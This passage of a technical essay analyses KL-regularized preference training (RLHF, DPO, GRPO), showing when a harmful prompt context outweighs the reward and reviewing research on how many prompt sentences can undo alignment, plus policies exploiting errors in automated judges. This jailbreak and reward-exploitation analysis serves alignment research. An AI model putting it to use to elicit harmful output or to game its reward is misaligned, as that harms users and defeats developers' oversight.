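where p is the previous policy's probability of success at that prompt and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If success means a safe response, the shift is about 2/β at a prompt where half the responses are safe, and about 10/β where only 1% are. GRPO thus pushes harder where the previous policy is lopsided, though ε caps the shift at 1/(β√ε).

This formula uses the exact p, which a real run has to estimate from its samples. If 1% of responses are safe, a group of eight contains no safe response 92% of the time. Every reward then equals the group's mean, so the group provides no push towards safety.

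### Applying the reward afresh at each prompt

People who describe fine-tuning as conditioning may have different calculations in mind. The closed form applies the reward separately at each prompt, using the rewards for responses to that prompt and that prompt's normalizing constant, Z(x).

*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) builds this into a training method that defines a separate target distribution for each prompt. In one experiment, an English-to-French translation model had to write number words as digits, so that "two" became "2". Whether a translation passes depends on the English source, so the scoring rule needs both sentences as input. The original model met the requirement in 0.6% of its translations, and training raised this to about 70%.

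Another version, which replaced each prompt's normalizer Z(x) with a single running average, did much worse. Z(x) cancels when we compare responses to one prompt, but the method depends on it to balance prompts against one another. With a shared constant, each prompt's weight in training is proportional to its own Z(x), so prompts for which the original model almost never meets the requirement have very little influence.

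### Tilting whole texts and then conditioning

A language model also gives probabilities to whole texts, prompt included. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues write the tilt in this form, with a single normalizer for all texts. Let ρ(xy) be the reference's probability of prompt x followed by response y. We multiply it by exp(r(x,y)/β), and then condition on the prompt by dividing by the total for all texts that begin with x:

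ρ*(y|x) = ρ(xy) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Σ ρ(xy′) exp(r(x,y′)/β),

where the sum runs over all responses y′. Since ρ(xy) = ρ(x) π_ref(y|x), the factor ρ(x) cancels and leaves π*(y|x), the same answer as applying the reward afresh.

For example, suppose that 90% of texts begin with an ordinary prompt, after which the reference is harmful 10% of the time. The other 10% begin with a dangerous prompt, after which it is harmful 90% of the time. Safe responses score 2, harmful ones score 0, and β = 1, so the tilt multiplies the probability of every safe text by 7.39. Among texts with the dangerous prompt, the weight of the harmful ones stays at 0.09 and the weight of the safe ones rises from 0.01 to 0.074, so 55% are harmful. If we start from the dangerous prompt instead, the reference's odds of harm are 9 to 1. The tilt divides these odds by 7.39, which gives 1.22 to 1, or 55% again.

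The tilt changes how common each prompt is, because it reweights prompts in proportion to Z(x). In this example, the dangerous prompt falls from 10% of texts to 2.6%. This has no effect on a deployed model, since users write the prompts. A penalty that depends only on the prompt, such as taking ten points off every response to a dangerous prompt, makes that prompt rarer in the tilted distribution of texts but leaves the answers to it as harmful as before.

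The two calculations agree because both steps are multiplications, so their order makes no difference. Conditioning on the prompt multiplies a text's probability by 1 if the text begins with x and by 0 otherwise, while the reward multiplies it by exp(r/β). In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) require any sensible update to give the same result whether two pieces of evidence arrive together or one after the other. They prove that the penalty for leaving the prior must then be a KL divergence. If a developer penalizes departures from the reference in some other way, the two calculations may disagree.

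The agreement also requires the text to end with the model's response. If the text includes a later reply from the user, tilting the whole conversation makes favorable replies more likely too, as though the policy could choose them. Suppose response A always leads to a reward of 1, while response B leads to a reward of 4 if the user replies in a certain way, which happens 10% of the time, and 0 otherwise. B's expected reward is 0.4, so at β = 1 the penalized objective favors A by 0.6 nats, but tilting whole conversations favors B by 0.85 nats. Levine describes this problem for control in general and calls the resulting behavior risk-seeking.

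### Carrying a reweighting over to other prompts

Training covers only some prompts. Computing the optimal policy for each prompt can give a different answer from assuming that the model learns one reweighting during training, which makes some responses more likely and others less, and applies it to every prompt.

In this example, a user asks two separate questions, whether it's fine to clean a sink with vinegar and baking soda, and whether it's fine to clean it with vinegar and bleach. The possible answers to each are "Yes, that's fine" and "No, don't". The right answer is yes for baking soda, which is harmless with vinegar, and no for bleach, which gives off chlorine gas when mixed with it. The reward is 2 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, and β = 1.

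| Question: may I mix vinegar with… | Reference probability of "yes" | Reward for "yes" / "no" | "Yes" with the reward applied afresh | "Yes" with the reweighting from the baking soda question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baking soda? | 70% | 2 / 0 | 95% | 95% |
| bleach? | 30% | 0 / 2 | 5% | 76% |

On the baking soda question, the reward multiplies the odds of "yes" by 7.39. Using that same factor on the bleach question raises the probability of a dangerous answer from 30% to 76%, but evaluating the reward on the bleach question itself lowers it to 5%.

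If a response's reward is the same after every prompt, as with a ban on curse words, carrying over the weight of each response gives the exact result. Carrying over the single number T may still fail, because the mix of responses within each class can differ between prompts, as it did with the disguised responses. The error can make the policy either safer or less safe than the closed form. For example, if the reward model separates safe from harmful responses by 3 points on ordinary prompts but by only 1 point on dangerous ones, carrying over the larger shift makes the policy safer.

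In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, too, log-likelihood ratios add exactly only if each one takes the earlier evidence into account. A doctor who adds separately measured ratios for two test results assumes that the tests are independent given the patient's condition. T(x) adds exactly because we compute it from the reference's responses to x. A shift measured at other prompts adds exactly only if it happens to be the same at x, and whether a trained network carries its reweighting over to x at all is an empirical question.

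### How far each term can move

By Bayes' rule, each new sentence in the prompt adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to L(x). This ratio is the probability the reference model gives the sentence in texts where a harmful response follows, divided by the probability it gives the sentence in texts where a safe response follows. Some sentences leave L(x) unchanged or lower it, but the penalized objective doesn't limit the total, and someone who wants a harmful answer can choose sentences that all raise L(x).

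The reward, by contrast, has a bounded effect. It can separate safe and harmful responses more widely when a prompt is dangerous, but T(x) cannot exceed the reward's range divided by β, however long the prompt becomes. Lowering β raises this limit but does not remove it. When two prompts have the same T, the optimal policy also preserves the full difference in their reference log-odds of harm. If one prompt's log-odds are 12 nats higher than the other's under the reference model, they are also 12 nats higher under the optimal policy.

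## When the reward outweighs a harmful context

The optimal policy's log-odds of harm are L(x) − T(x), so harm is more likely than not exactly when L(x) exceeds T(x). The probability of harm is σ(L(x) − T(x)), where σ is the logistic function, also used in the Bradley-Terry model. Keeping L(x) below T(x) is only a minimum requirement, since a policy that does harm 40% of the time also meets it.

### The threshold in numbers

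Suppose every safe response to a prompt scores one point more than every harmful one. At β = 0.1, T is 10 nats. T drops to 3 nats if either the gap shrinks to 0.3 points or β rises to 1/3. The table gives the optimal policy's probability of harm for both values of T.

| Harm under the reference | L (nats) | Harm at T = 3 | Harm at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.05% | 0.00005% |
| 50% | 0 | 4.7% | 0.005% |
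| 99.9% | 6.9 | 98% | 4% |
| 99.999% | 11.5 | 99.98% | 82% |

At T = 10, the reward lowers the probability of a harmful response from 99.9% to 4% for one prompt, but only from 99.999% to 82% for another. The two prompts are hard to tell apart by sampling from the reference. If we drew a hundred responses to each, there would be a 90% chance that all the responses to the first were harmful, and those to the second would almost certainly all be harmful. The prompts differ in how rare safe responses are, which few people would think to measure.

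Reducing the probability of harm to h requires a reward shift of T = L + ln[(1 − h)/h]. For a target of 1%, that is 4.6 nats more than L, or 11.5 nats for the 99.9% prompt and 16.1 for the 99.999% prompt. Every tenfold increase in the reference's odds of harm adds another 2.3 nats, and a longer prompt can raise those odds tenfold many times over.

On the benign prompt, where the reference does harm 1% of the time, the policies at T = 3 and T = 10 both do harm less than 0.1% of the time. At T = 3, a sample of 1,000 responses has a 60% chance of containing no harmful ones, and it takes about 6,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At T = 10, the same chance would require millions of responses. A test with a moderate number of benign prompts will therefore often give both policies a perfect score. On the prompt where the reference does harm 99.9% of the time, ten responses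 are enough to tell the policies apart.

### What an average hides

If all safe responses have the same reward and all harmful responses have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the relative probabilities of responses within each class. Its divergence from the reference then depends only on the total probability of each class. At T = 10, the divergence is 0.01 nats on the benign prompt and 6.4 nats on the 99.9% prompt. If 1% of prompts are like the 99.9% prompt and the rest are benign, the average is 0.07 nats. Someone who sees only this average might conclude that training has barely changed the model, even though it has nearly reversed the model's behavior on 1% of prompts.

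A much worse policy would have the same average divergence. Suppose that on 1% of prompts the reference does harm 0.1% of the time, and that a faulty reward has raised the policy's rate to 96%. The divergence on those prompts is again 6.4 nats, because the penalty doesn't depend on which class is harmful.

Average rates of harm can also mislead. Across the original mix of prompts, the reference does harm 2% of the time, and about half of that harm comes from the dangerous prompts. At T = 3 the overall rate falls to 1%, but nearly all of the improvement is on benign prompts, and the policy still does harm 98% of the time on the dangerous ones.

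A low divergence at a single prompt also doesn't show that the reference was already safe there. At T = 10, the optimal policy's divergence on the 99.999% prompt is only 1.6 nats, a quarter of its divergence on the 99.9% prompt, although the policy is far more harmful on the 99.999% prompt. Moving further from the reference would increase the penalty more than the reward.

### The least divergence that a safe policy needs

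We can work out how much divergence any policy needs, whatever method produced it. Let p be the reference's total probability of a safe response to some prompt, and let q be the policy's. For a safe response y,

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = log(q/p) + log[π(y|x, safe)/π_ref(y|x, safe)],

and harmful responses obey the same formula with 1 − q and 1 − p. Averaging over the policy's responses splits the divergence into a part between the two classes and a part within each class. The parts within classes are KL divergences themselves, so they cannot be negative. Dropping them leaves

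KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≥ q ln(1/p) − ln 2.

The second step holds because −(1 − q) ln(1 − p) is never negative and q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is at least −ln 2, or about −0.69.

For a policy that is safe 95% of the time, the middle expression comes to 6.4 nats when the reference is safe once in 1,000 responses and 10.7 nats when it is safe once in 100,000. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is therefore 0.64 or 1.07 points of reward. A safe response earns one point more than a harmful one, so switching to this policy raises the objective on the first prompt but not on the second, as the threshold predicts.

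Exchanging the two classes in the bound shows that the penalty also limits harm on prompts where the reference is rarely harmful. If the reference produces a harmful response once in a million samples, a policy that does so half the time has a divergence of at least 6.2 nats. At β = 0.1, a faulty reward would have to favor harmful responses strongly enough to offset a penalty of 0.62 points. If the reference is harmful 1% of the time, the minimum divergence for the same policy is only 1.6 nats.

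This protection is weaker against occasional harm. Raising the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to one in a hundred takes only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, because the policy still rarely produces it. The bound also applies to one prompt at a time, so a cap on the average divergence would still allow a large divergence on a small share of prompts.

### The threshold for a pair of responses

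Yang and colleagues state the threshold for two individual responses, one of which people prefer. The optimal policy gives the preferred response more probability only if

log[π_ref(preferred|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)] > −[r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)]/β.

The policy that maximizes the penalized objective favors the worse response when the reference model's log-odds for it over the better one exceed the reward gap divided by β. With a gap of one point and β = 0.1, this happens when the reference model gives the worse response more than about 22,000 times the probability of the better one.

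A ratio that large is common between whole texts, because any particular long text is very improbable. For the same reason, the threshold for pairs can give a different answer from the threshold for classes. Suppose the reference spreads 90% of its probability evenly over 1,000 ways of phrasing a safe answer and puts the other 10% on one harmful sentence. The harmful sentence is then 111 times as probable as any one safe phrasing, a difference of 4.7 nats. A reward shift of 3 nats toward the safe answers is too small to reverse this, so the optimal policy still gives the harmful sentence more probability than any one safe phrasing. But its total probability of harm is only 0.6%. A failure on a pair therefore does not show that the policy is usually harmful. L(x), which counts all the responses, determines how often a user sees harm.

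### Whether DPO and RLHF have different optima

Yang and colleagues also present a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives only if every pair in the data meets the condition above. Otherwise, they argue, DPO optimizes for an advantage over the reference model instead of agreement with human preferences. If this were true, a developer worried about harmful contexts would have a principled reason to choose one method over the other.

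The substitution that removes the reward from DPO's loss is an identity at the optimum, whether or not the policy ends up favoring the preferred response. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix but maintain that the objectives still differ, because the DPO loss always falls as the policy moves further towards the preferred response.

That would be so if judges never chose the other response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, they sometimes do. Take a safe and a harmful response with a reward gap of one point, let β be 0.1, and suppose the reference favors the harmful one by 11.5 nats. Judges choose the safe response 73% of the time and the harmful one 27% of the time. With unlimited data, both verdicts appear in these proportions. If m is the number of nats by which the policy has moved the log-odds towards the safe response, the average DPO loss is

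−0.73 log σ(βm) − 0.27 log σ(−βm).

The loss is lowest where σ(βm) = 0.73, so βm = 1 and m = 10. This is the same shift that the closed form gives for RLHF. Both methods produce a policy that favors the harmful response by 1.5 nats.

The paper's proof includes only the comparisons that the preferred response wins. With those alone, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so no finite policy is optimal. But the same is true of pairs that the reference already ranks correctly, so the argument would also disprove the equivalence in the cases where it holds under the theorem. A reward model fitted to one-sided labels also has no finite optimum, because widening the gap between the two scores always improves its fit.

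Other researchers have proved the general result. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) shows that perfect optimization of either objective multiplies the reference's odds by [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β), where α is the true share of judges who prefer the response, regardless of the sign of the reference's log-odds. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) extends the equivalence to judges with differing tastes by noting that the DPO loss is the same likelihood that is maximized when training a reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) proves that both methods reach the best possible policy if data are unlimited and the models can represent the true reward and the optimal policy.

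Only the threshold part of the argument holds up, and it applies to both RLHF and DPO. Yang and colleagues agree that RLHF's optimum prefers the worse response past this threshold. They consider RLHF more transparent because a developer can trace the failure to a large β or a poor reward model. But the same two causes produce the same failure in DPO's optimum.

### Differences that arise in training

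Real training has limited data and limited models, so RLHF and DPO can produce different policies. Shi and colleagues show that if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF finds the best policy available and DPO may not. If the policy network is flexible enough but the reward model is too simple, DPO does better. DPO can also need more data than RLHF. In one construction, the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this has an error of roughly (k log d)/n, while DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n.

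*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. A single parameter controls the policy, and raising the first response's probability always lowers the second's. When some pairs appeared more often than others in the data, DPO could rank the best response last and earn less reward than the untrained policy. When every pair was compared ten times, reward rose instead. The closed-form optimum does not depend on how often each pair appears, so this failure comes entirely from the restricted policy.

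Another problem is that DPO's updates shrink as training proceeds. The weight on each comparison is σ(−βm), where m is how far the policy has moved from the reference toward the preferred response. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls as m grows, even if the policy still favors the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1 and the reference favors the rejected response by 3 nats. When the policy has reduced this to 1 nat, the weight has fallen to 0.12.

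How much this matters depends on β. At β = 0.1, a move of 2 nats leaves the weight at 0.45, close to its starting value. But if the reference favors the rejected response by 46 nats, the weight is about 0.01 by the time the policy is neutral. Calling the fading premature also assumes that the policy should move past neutral. If the closed-form optimum favors the rejected response, an update that fades before neutral may be taking the policy to that optimum.

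In practice, training often stops well short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. At the point of lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. Chen and colleagues also derive how low the loss on a pair must go before its ranking changes. If β = 0.1 and the reference model favors the wrong response by 46 nats, the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.01.

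### How often reference models rank pairs wrongly

Reference models rank a large share of preference pairs wrongly. Chen and colleagues tested 14 open models, including GPT-2 and tuned chat models with seven billion parameters. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, every model gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 45% to 47% of test pairs. Yuan and colleagues found that on UltraFeedback, a dataset where GPT-4 rated the responses, even a reference model that had already gone through preference training ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly.

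Length explains part of this. Preferred responses tend to be longer, and each added token lowers the probability of the whole text. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, accuracy on the HH-RLHF test pairs rose to between 49% and 53%, which is about chance. On a synthetic dataset of instructions, the same adjustment raised most models' accuracy from under 80% to over 90%. The adjusted figures better reflect what a model has learned about quality, but the model samples from the unadjusted probabilities, which are also the ones in the closed form.

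When the reference ranks two responses wrongly, the reward may reverse that ranking in the optimal policy. Yang and colleagues found that with Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would still prefer the worse response in 45.5% of pairs. The reward shifted the log-odds by only 0.20 nats on average, while the reference's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69 nats. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on rejected responses to produce worse references. These ranked between 53.2% and 60.1% of pairs wrongly, and the reward corrected the ranking in at most 0.3% of all pairs.

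These figures depend heavily on the scale of the reward. A shift of 0.20 nats at β = 0.1 implies an average reward gap of 0.02 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would then choose the better response only 50.5% of the time, which is implausibly low for real preferences.

Chen and colleagues instead derived the rewards from human votes, using a dataset with four votes per pair. A three-to-one vote implies a reward gap of 1.1 points, or 11 nats at β = 0.1. They replaced unanimous votes with odds of about 1,000 to 1, which gives 69 nats. They then computed how accurately the optimal policy would rank the pairs at five values of β from 0.01 to 10. For Meta's Llama 2 chat model, the optimal policy's accuracy ranged from 91% to 100%, while the model's own accuracy was 40%. The optimal policy therefore fails on nearly half of pairs by the earlier calculation, but on a tenth or fewer by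 this one. Four votes are too few to measure a strong preference, and the figure for unanimous pairs mostly reflects the chosen odds.

Neither calculation shows how often a prompt has L(x) above T(x). Most of these pairs contrast a more helpful answer with a less helpful one, and each compares only two particular texts. Estimating L(x) would require sampling many responses to a prompt and classifying them as safe or harmful, or finding a way to estimate the total probability of the rare class. The pair measurements do show that preference training often starts from a reference model whose ranking differs from the judges', sometimes by tens of nats.

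### How developers choose β

Most developers choose β by training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Chen and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for their smaller models and used only 0.1 for the largest. Yang and colleagues also measured their violation rate at 0.1. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, tested values from 0.0005 to 0.3. Ziegler and colleagues used values in the same range, 0.03 and 0.1, in reinforcement learning, though the numbers are comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale.

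Kruzhilov shows that if judges choose according to σ(reward gap/s), where s measures how noisy they are, the β in DPO equals the KL coefficient divided by s. The usual derivation sets s to 1. If s is 2, DPO at β = 0.1 corresponds to a KL coefficient of 0.2, and a one-point reward gap shifts the log-odds by 5 nats instead of 10.

If held-out prompts are mostly benign, results on them will barely differ between a T of 3 and a T of 10, as the worked example showed. A β chosen by those results will therefore depend more on fluency, helpfulness and variety than on behavior in harmful contexts.

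A small β also does not guarantee a large shift in the trained policy. In DPO, β multiplies every update, so reducing it slows learning. Kruzhilov trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a preference dataset with a fixed learning rate. The final divergence from the reference was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002. At β = 0.0005 the policy hardly moved, although the closed form gives a shift of 2,000 nats for a one-point reward gap. Kruzhilov explains this with a simple model in which training stops once updates fall below some size τ. In this model, the policy does not move at all if β is below 2τ, and it moves furthest when β is about 4.6τ. The optimum is unaffected, and retuning the learning rate or using an adaptive optimizer partly hides the problem. Even so, T cannot be inferred from β without checking how far training got.

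β can also be seen as the penalty weight that enforces a limit on divergence. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) take this view in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* and argue that using the same β for all preference pairs may be a poor choice. Their method raises or lowers β slightly for each pair, depending on whether the change would help the model separate the two responses. It did better than ordinary DPO on general chatbot benchmarks, but it was not designed for harmful contexts and those benchmarks do not test them.

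### Why not lower β everywhere?

Lowering β can reduce harm, but it also magnifies the reward's errors, as it did with the disguised responses in the previous section. In the worked example, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises T from 10 to 20 nats and reduces harm on the 99.999% prompt from 82% to 0.02%.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple case in which the reference produces bad outputs with a small probability ε, and an automated judge mistakenly scores them γ points above the good ones. In the notation used here, bad outputs become the majority once γ/β exceeds ln[(1 − ε)/ε]. This is the same threshold between L and T, but with the reward favoring the bad outputs. L is now strongly negative and the reward shift is negative too, so the policy's safety depends on the reference.

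Suppose ε is 0.1% and the judge overrates bad outputs by half a point. At β = 0.1, the tilt adds 5 nats to their log-odds, and the optimal policy produces them 13% of the time. Halving β to 0.05, which fixed the policy's behavior on the dangerous prompt, doubles the tilt to 10 nats here and raises the share of bad outputs to 96%.

| | Reference | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm where the reward is right by 1 point | 99.999% | 82% | 0.02% |
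| Harm where the reward is wrong by 0.5 points | 0.1% | 13% | 96% |

Such an error is hard to find in advance. If a bad output's true score is one point below a good one's, the judge's average squared error on the reference's own outputs is only about 0.002, because 999 outputs in 1,000 are good and the judge scores them correctly. A developer who asks experts to check 100 outputs has a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones.

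Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore recommend collecting expert labels on a different sample, which gives more weight to outputs that a tilted policy might favor. They start from the policy that training against the current judge would produce and shift the sample further towards its rarer outputs. In their simple case, the number of labels needed from the reference's outputs grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, while the number needed from the reweighted sample does not depend on ε. They also tested the method on writing clinical notes and on a controlled task about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The policy still exploited the judge's errors when the judge was corrected with labels on the reference's outputs, and labels on the reweighted sample reduced this exploitation. A developer who has corrected the judge in this way can use a lower β, which gives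 a larger T on the prompts where the reference favors harm.

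## How much prompt it takes to undo the reward

The reward shift T(x) has an upper limit, but a longer prompt can keep raising L(x). The prompt length needed to outweigh the reward depends on how many nats each sentence adds to L(x). Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) calculate this length in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* by treating a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component.

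### Two components and their weights

Suppose that the model's distribution over whole texts is

P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text),

where P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is a small number. It is as if a biased coin toss, made once before the text begins, decided which of two writers produces all of it. Wolf and colleagues motivate this with the training data, which come from many sources, some toxic and some polite. Sorting the sources into two groups gives two components. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a related picture, in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They leave open how much of a model's behavior this explains.

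A prompt s is evidence about which component is at work. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved component after the prompt are

w₋(s)/w₊(s) = [α/(1 − α)] · [P₋(s)/P₊(s)],

where w₋(s) and w₊(s) are the components' new weights. The likelihood ratio for the prompt is the product of the ratios for its sentences, each conditional on the sentences before it. On the log scale, every sentence therefore adds or subtracts some number of nats.

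If α is one in a million, the log-odds start at −13.8. If each sentence then adds 5 nats, the ill-behaved component has a weight of 2% after two sentences, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. Someone who tested only prompts of one or two sentences would see almost no sign of this increase.

The weights have to apply to whole texts, because if α were instead the fixed share of ill-behaved responses after every prompt, no prompt could raise that share. When every response from P₋ is harmful and every response from P₊ is safe, the log-odds of the two components equal L(x).

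### How long the prompt has to be

Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behavior, such as politeness, and measure a model by the average score of its next sentence. They make three assumptions. First, the weight α is greater than zero. Second, the ill-behaved component, P₋, has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after every prompt. Third, the two components remain easy to tell apart, meaning that in texts from P₋, the KL divergence of P₋'s next-sentence distribution from P₊'s averages more than d nats, however many sentences have come before.

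Under these assumptions, for any positive ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than

(1/d)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences, rounded up. The proof starts from the fact that KL divergences add up along a text. Over n sentences from P₋, the log-likelihood ratio in favor of P₋ therefore averages more than nd nats. At least one text must reach the average, and after that text the weight of P₊ is below e^(−nd)/α. Scores span two units, so the model's average score can differ from that of P₋ by at most twice this weight. At the length in the theorem, the difference is at most ε/2.

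If log 1/α is 18, d is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. Making α a million times smaller adds only 2.8 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

The theorem establishes that such a prompt exists, but not that a user could find it. Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long texts from P₋ have the same effect if the log-likelihood ratio doesn't vary too much from text to text. The lengths are upper limits, so shorter prompts may work too. But the score covers only the next sentence, and a response that starts badly may still improve.

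### Protective prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

Developers often place fixed instructions before the user's text. If these read like text from the well-behaved component, they are evidence for P₊, which the user's text has to cancel first. Wolf and colleagues show that a protective prompt of m sentences raises the limit on the required length by

(d′/d)m + (σ/d)√(m/δ) + 1

sentences, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d′ is an upper limit on the average evidence per sentence for P₊, and σ² limits the variance of that evidence per sentence. The result also requires that the components remain distinguishable after any text that ends on a badly behaved sentence, and that P₊ always gives such a sentence a lower probability than P₋ does. With d′/d = 1.5, σ/d = 0.35 and δ = 0.1, ten protective sentences add about 20 to the limit. The added protection is roughly proportional to the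 length of the instructions.

In a conversation, the model's replies become part of the context. An early refusal is evidence for P₊, so it makes later refusals more likely. Wolf and colleagues prove that a user can still overcome this, but the upper bound on how much text it takes grows with the total length of the model's replies.

Another defense is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and shows the user the one with the highest score. The user sees a bad response only if all n are bad. When P₊ has a very small weight w₊, the chance that at least one response comes from it is about n·w₊, so the user's text has to make w₊ about n times smaller, which takes (log n)/d more sentences. With n = 100 and d = 5, the developer has to generate a hundred responses to make the user write less than one extra sentence. Where harm is almost certain, best-of-100 has the same effect on the log-odds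 as a reward shift of 4.6 nats.

### What a reward shift adds

Suppose that training leaves both components as they are and changes only their weights, lowering the log-odds of P₋ by T nats. Each sentence still supplies as much evidence as before. To reach the same odds, the prompt must supply T more nats, which takes

T/d more sentences.

At T = 10, this is two sentences if d is 5 and half a sentence if d is 20. If rewards are constant within the safe and harmful classes, halving β doubles T and so doubles the number of added sentences. A reward shift that removes nearly all harm on benign prompts may therefore add very little to the prompt length needed to elicit harm.

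The exact optimum can do better than this, because the tilt also reweights the responses within each component. As the weight of P₋ approaches one, the optimal policy approaches a tilted version of P₋ rather than P₋ itself. Suppose P₋ still gives a safe response 1% of the time after every prompt. The reference's log-odds of harm then never rise above 4.6 nats, so with T = 10 the optimal policy responds harmfully less than 0.5% of the time, however long the prompt. A prompt can undo the reward only if P₋'s own log-odds of harm exceed T. P₋ may itself contain a smaller component that is this consistently harmful, but its lower weight means the prompt has to be longer.

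### Estimates from Llama 2

No one knows how to extract the components of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model served as P₊, and a copy of it fine-tuned on statements showing the opposite behavior served as P₋. They studied two behaviors, agreeableness and hostility to immigration. For agreeableness, they estimated d at about 20 nats per sentence, d′ at 30 and σ² at 50. For hostility to immigration, d was roughly half as large.

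Across the paper's experiments, log 1/α ranges from 18 to 30 and d from 5 to 20, so the weight α of the ill-behaved component would lie between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. At ε = 0.1, the theorem's limit is between two and seven sentences.

A second experiment compared the chat model with an ill-behaved stand-in as both received more and more ill-behaved text. The theoretical upper bound on the divergence between them after n sentences is log(1 + e^(log 1/α − dn)). This bound starts near log 1/α, falls by about d per sentence and then levels off near zero. A line fitted to the first three sentences gave a ratio of log 1/α to d of about 3. Hand classification of the chat model's responses showed that its behavior deteriorated after a similar number of sentences. Llama 2's default protective prompt delayed the deterioration by about one sentence.

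The ratio of three sentences is more trustworthy than the separate values of α and d. In an exact mixture, the model gives every text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it, so the divergences at successive sentences cannot add up to more than log 1/α. But a straight-line fall from log 1/α to zero over three sentences adds up to twice that (1 + 2/3 + 1/3), so the fitted α cannot be the weight of an exact component. Wolf and colleagues caution that their stand-in is not a true component and that the formula behind the fit is only an upper limit.

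The chat model also behaved differently in the two experiments. It stayed well-behaved throughout the first, which is why it could serve as P₊, but became ill-behaved in the second. The ill-behaved texts differed in format, so the strength of the evidence evidently depends on more than what the sentences express, and a single d per behavior cannot capture this.

### Whether RLHF raises the separation

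Wolf and colleagues repeated the second experiment on the pretrained Llama 2 model, which had no alignment training. For both behaviors, they estimated d at 1 to 2 nats, about a fifth of the chat model's value. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to bring out with a prompt.

A higher d could cancel the benefit of the reward. Suppose the log-odds of P₋ start at −6 and d is 1.5, so four sentences make the components equally likely. A reward shift T of 10 nats raises the number of sentences needed to 10.7 if d stays the same. If d also rises to 7.5, the number falls to 2.1, which is fewer than before training. T would have to be 24 nats to keep the number at four.

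The evidence for the conjecture is weak. The pretrained model's texts were formatted differently from the chat model's, which may account for some of the difference in d. The pretrained model also began to respond badly after a single sentence, while all of the chat model's responses were still good.

Some newer evidence suggests that training changes how strongly context affects a model's answers. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures how much a described persona changes models' answers before and after training. The average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size, depending on the model. In the open model OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of personal attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Training therefore doesn't scale the effect of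 all evidence by the same factor.

Changing the weights of fixed components can alter d when there are many of them, but not when there are only two. Suppose P₊ combines courteous and gruff speakers, and training removes most of the weight from the gruff ones. A rude sentence then becomes much less probable under P₊, so it is stronger evidence for P₋. Training may also alter the components themselves. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a change in the weights of personas from damage to a model's ability to keep them apart. Such damage would make context a weaker guide to behavior. Whether training changes the weights or the components, T/d with the old value of d would give the wrong prompt length.

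### Harmful text in the training data

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, also argue that alignment leaves models open to jailbreaks, prompts that get an aligned model to do harm. They split each prompt into a concept, such as baking a cake, and a query, the way of asking about it. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that the query affects only their probabilities.

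Their first theorem concerns pretraining. It is a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of result that limits how much worse models perform on new data than on their training data, averaged over a distribution of models. The error here is the total variation distance between the model's answers and those in the world's text, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Let h be the share of training prompts with a harmful concept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on such prompts is at most

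(training error + ϱ)/h, where ϱ = √{[D + log(1/δ)]/(2n)}.

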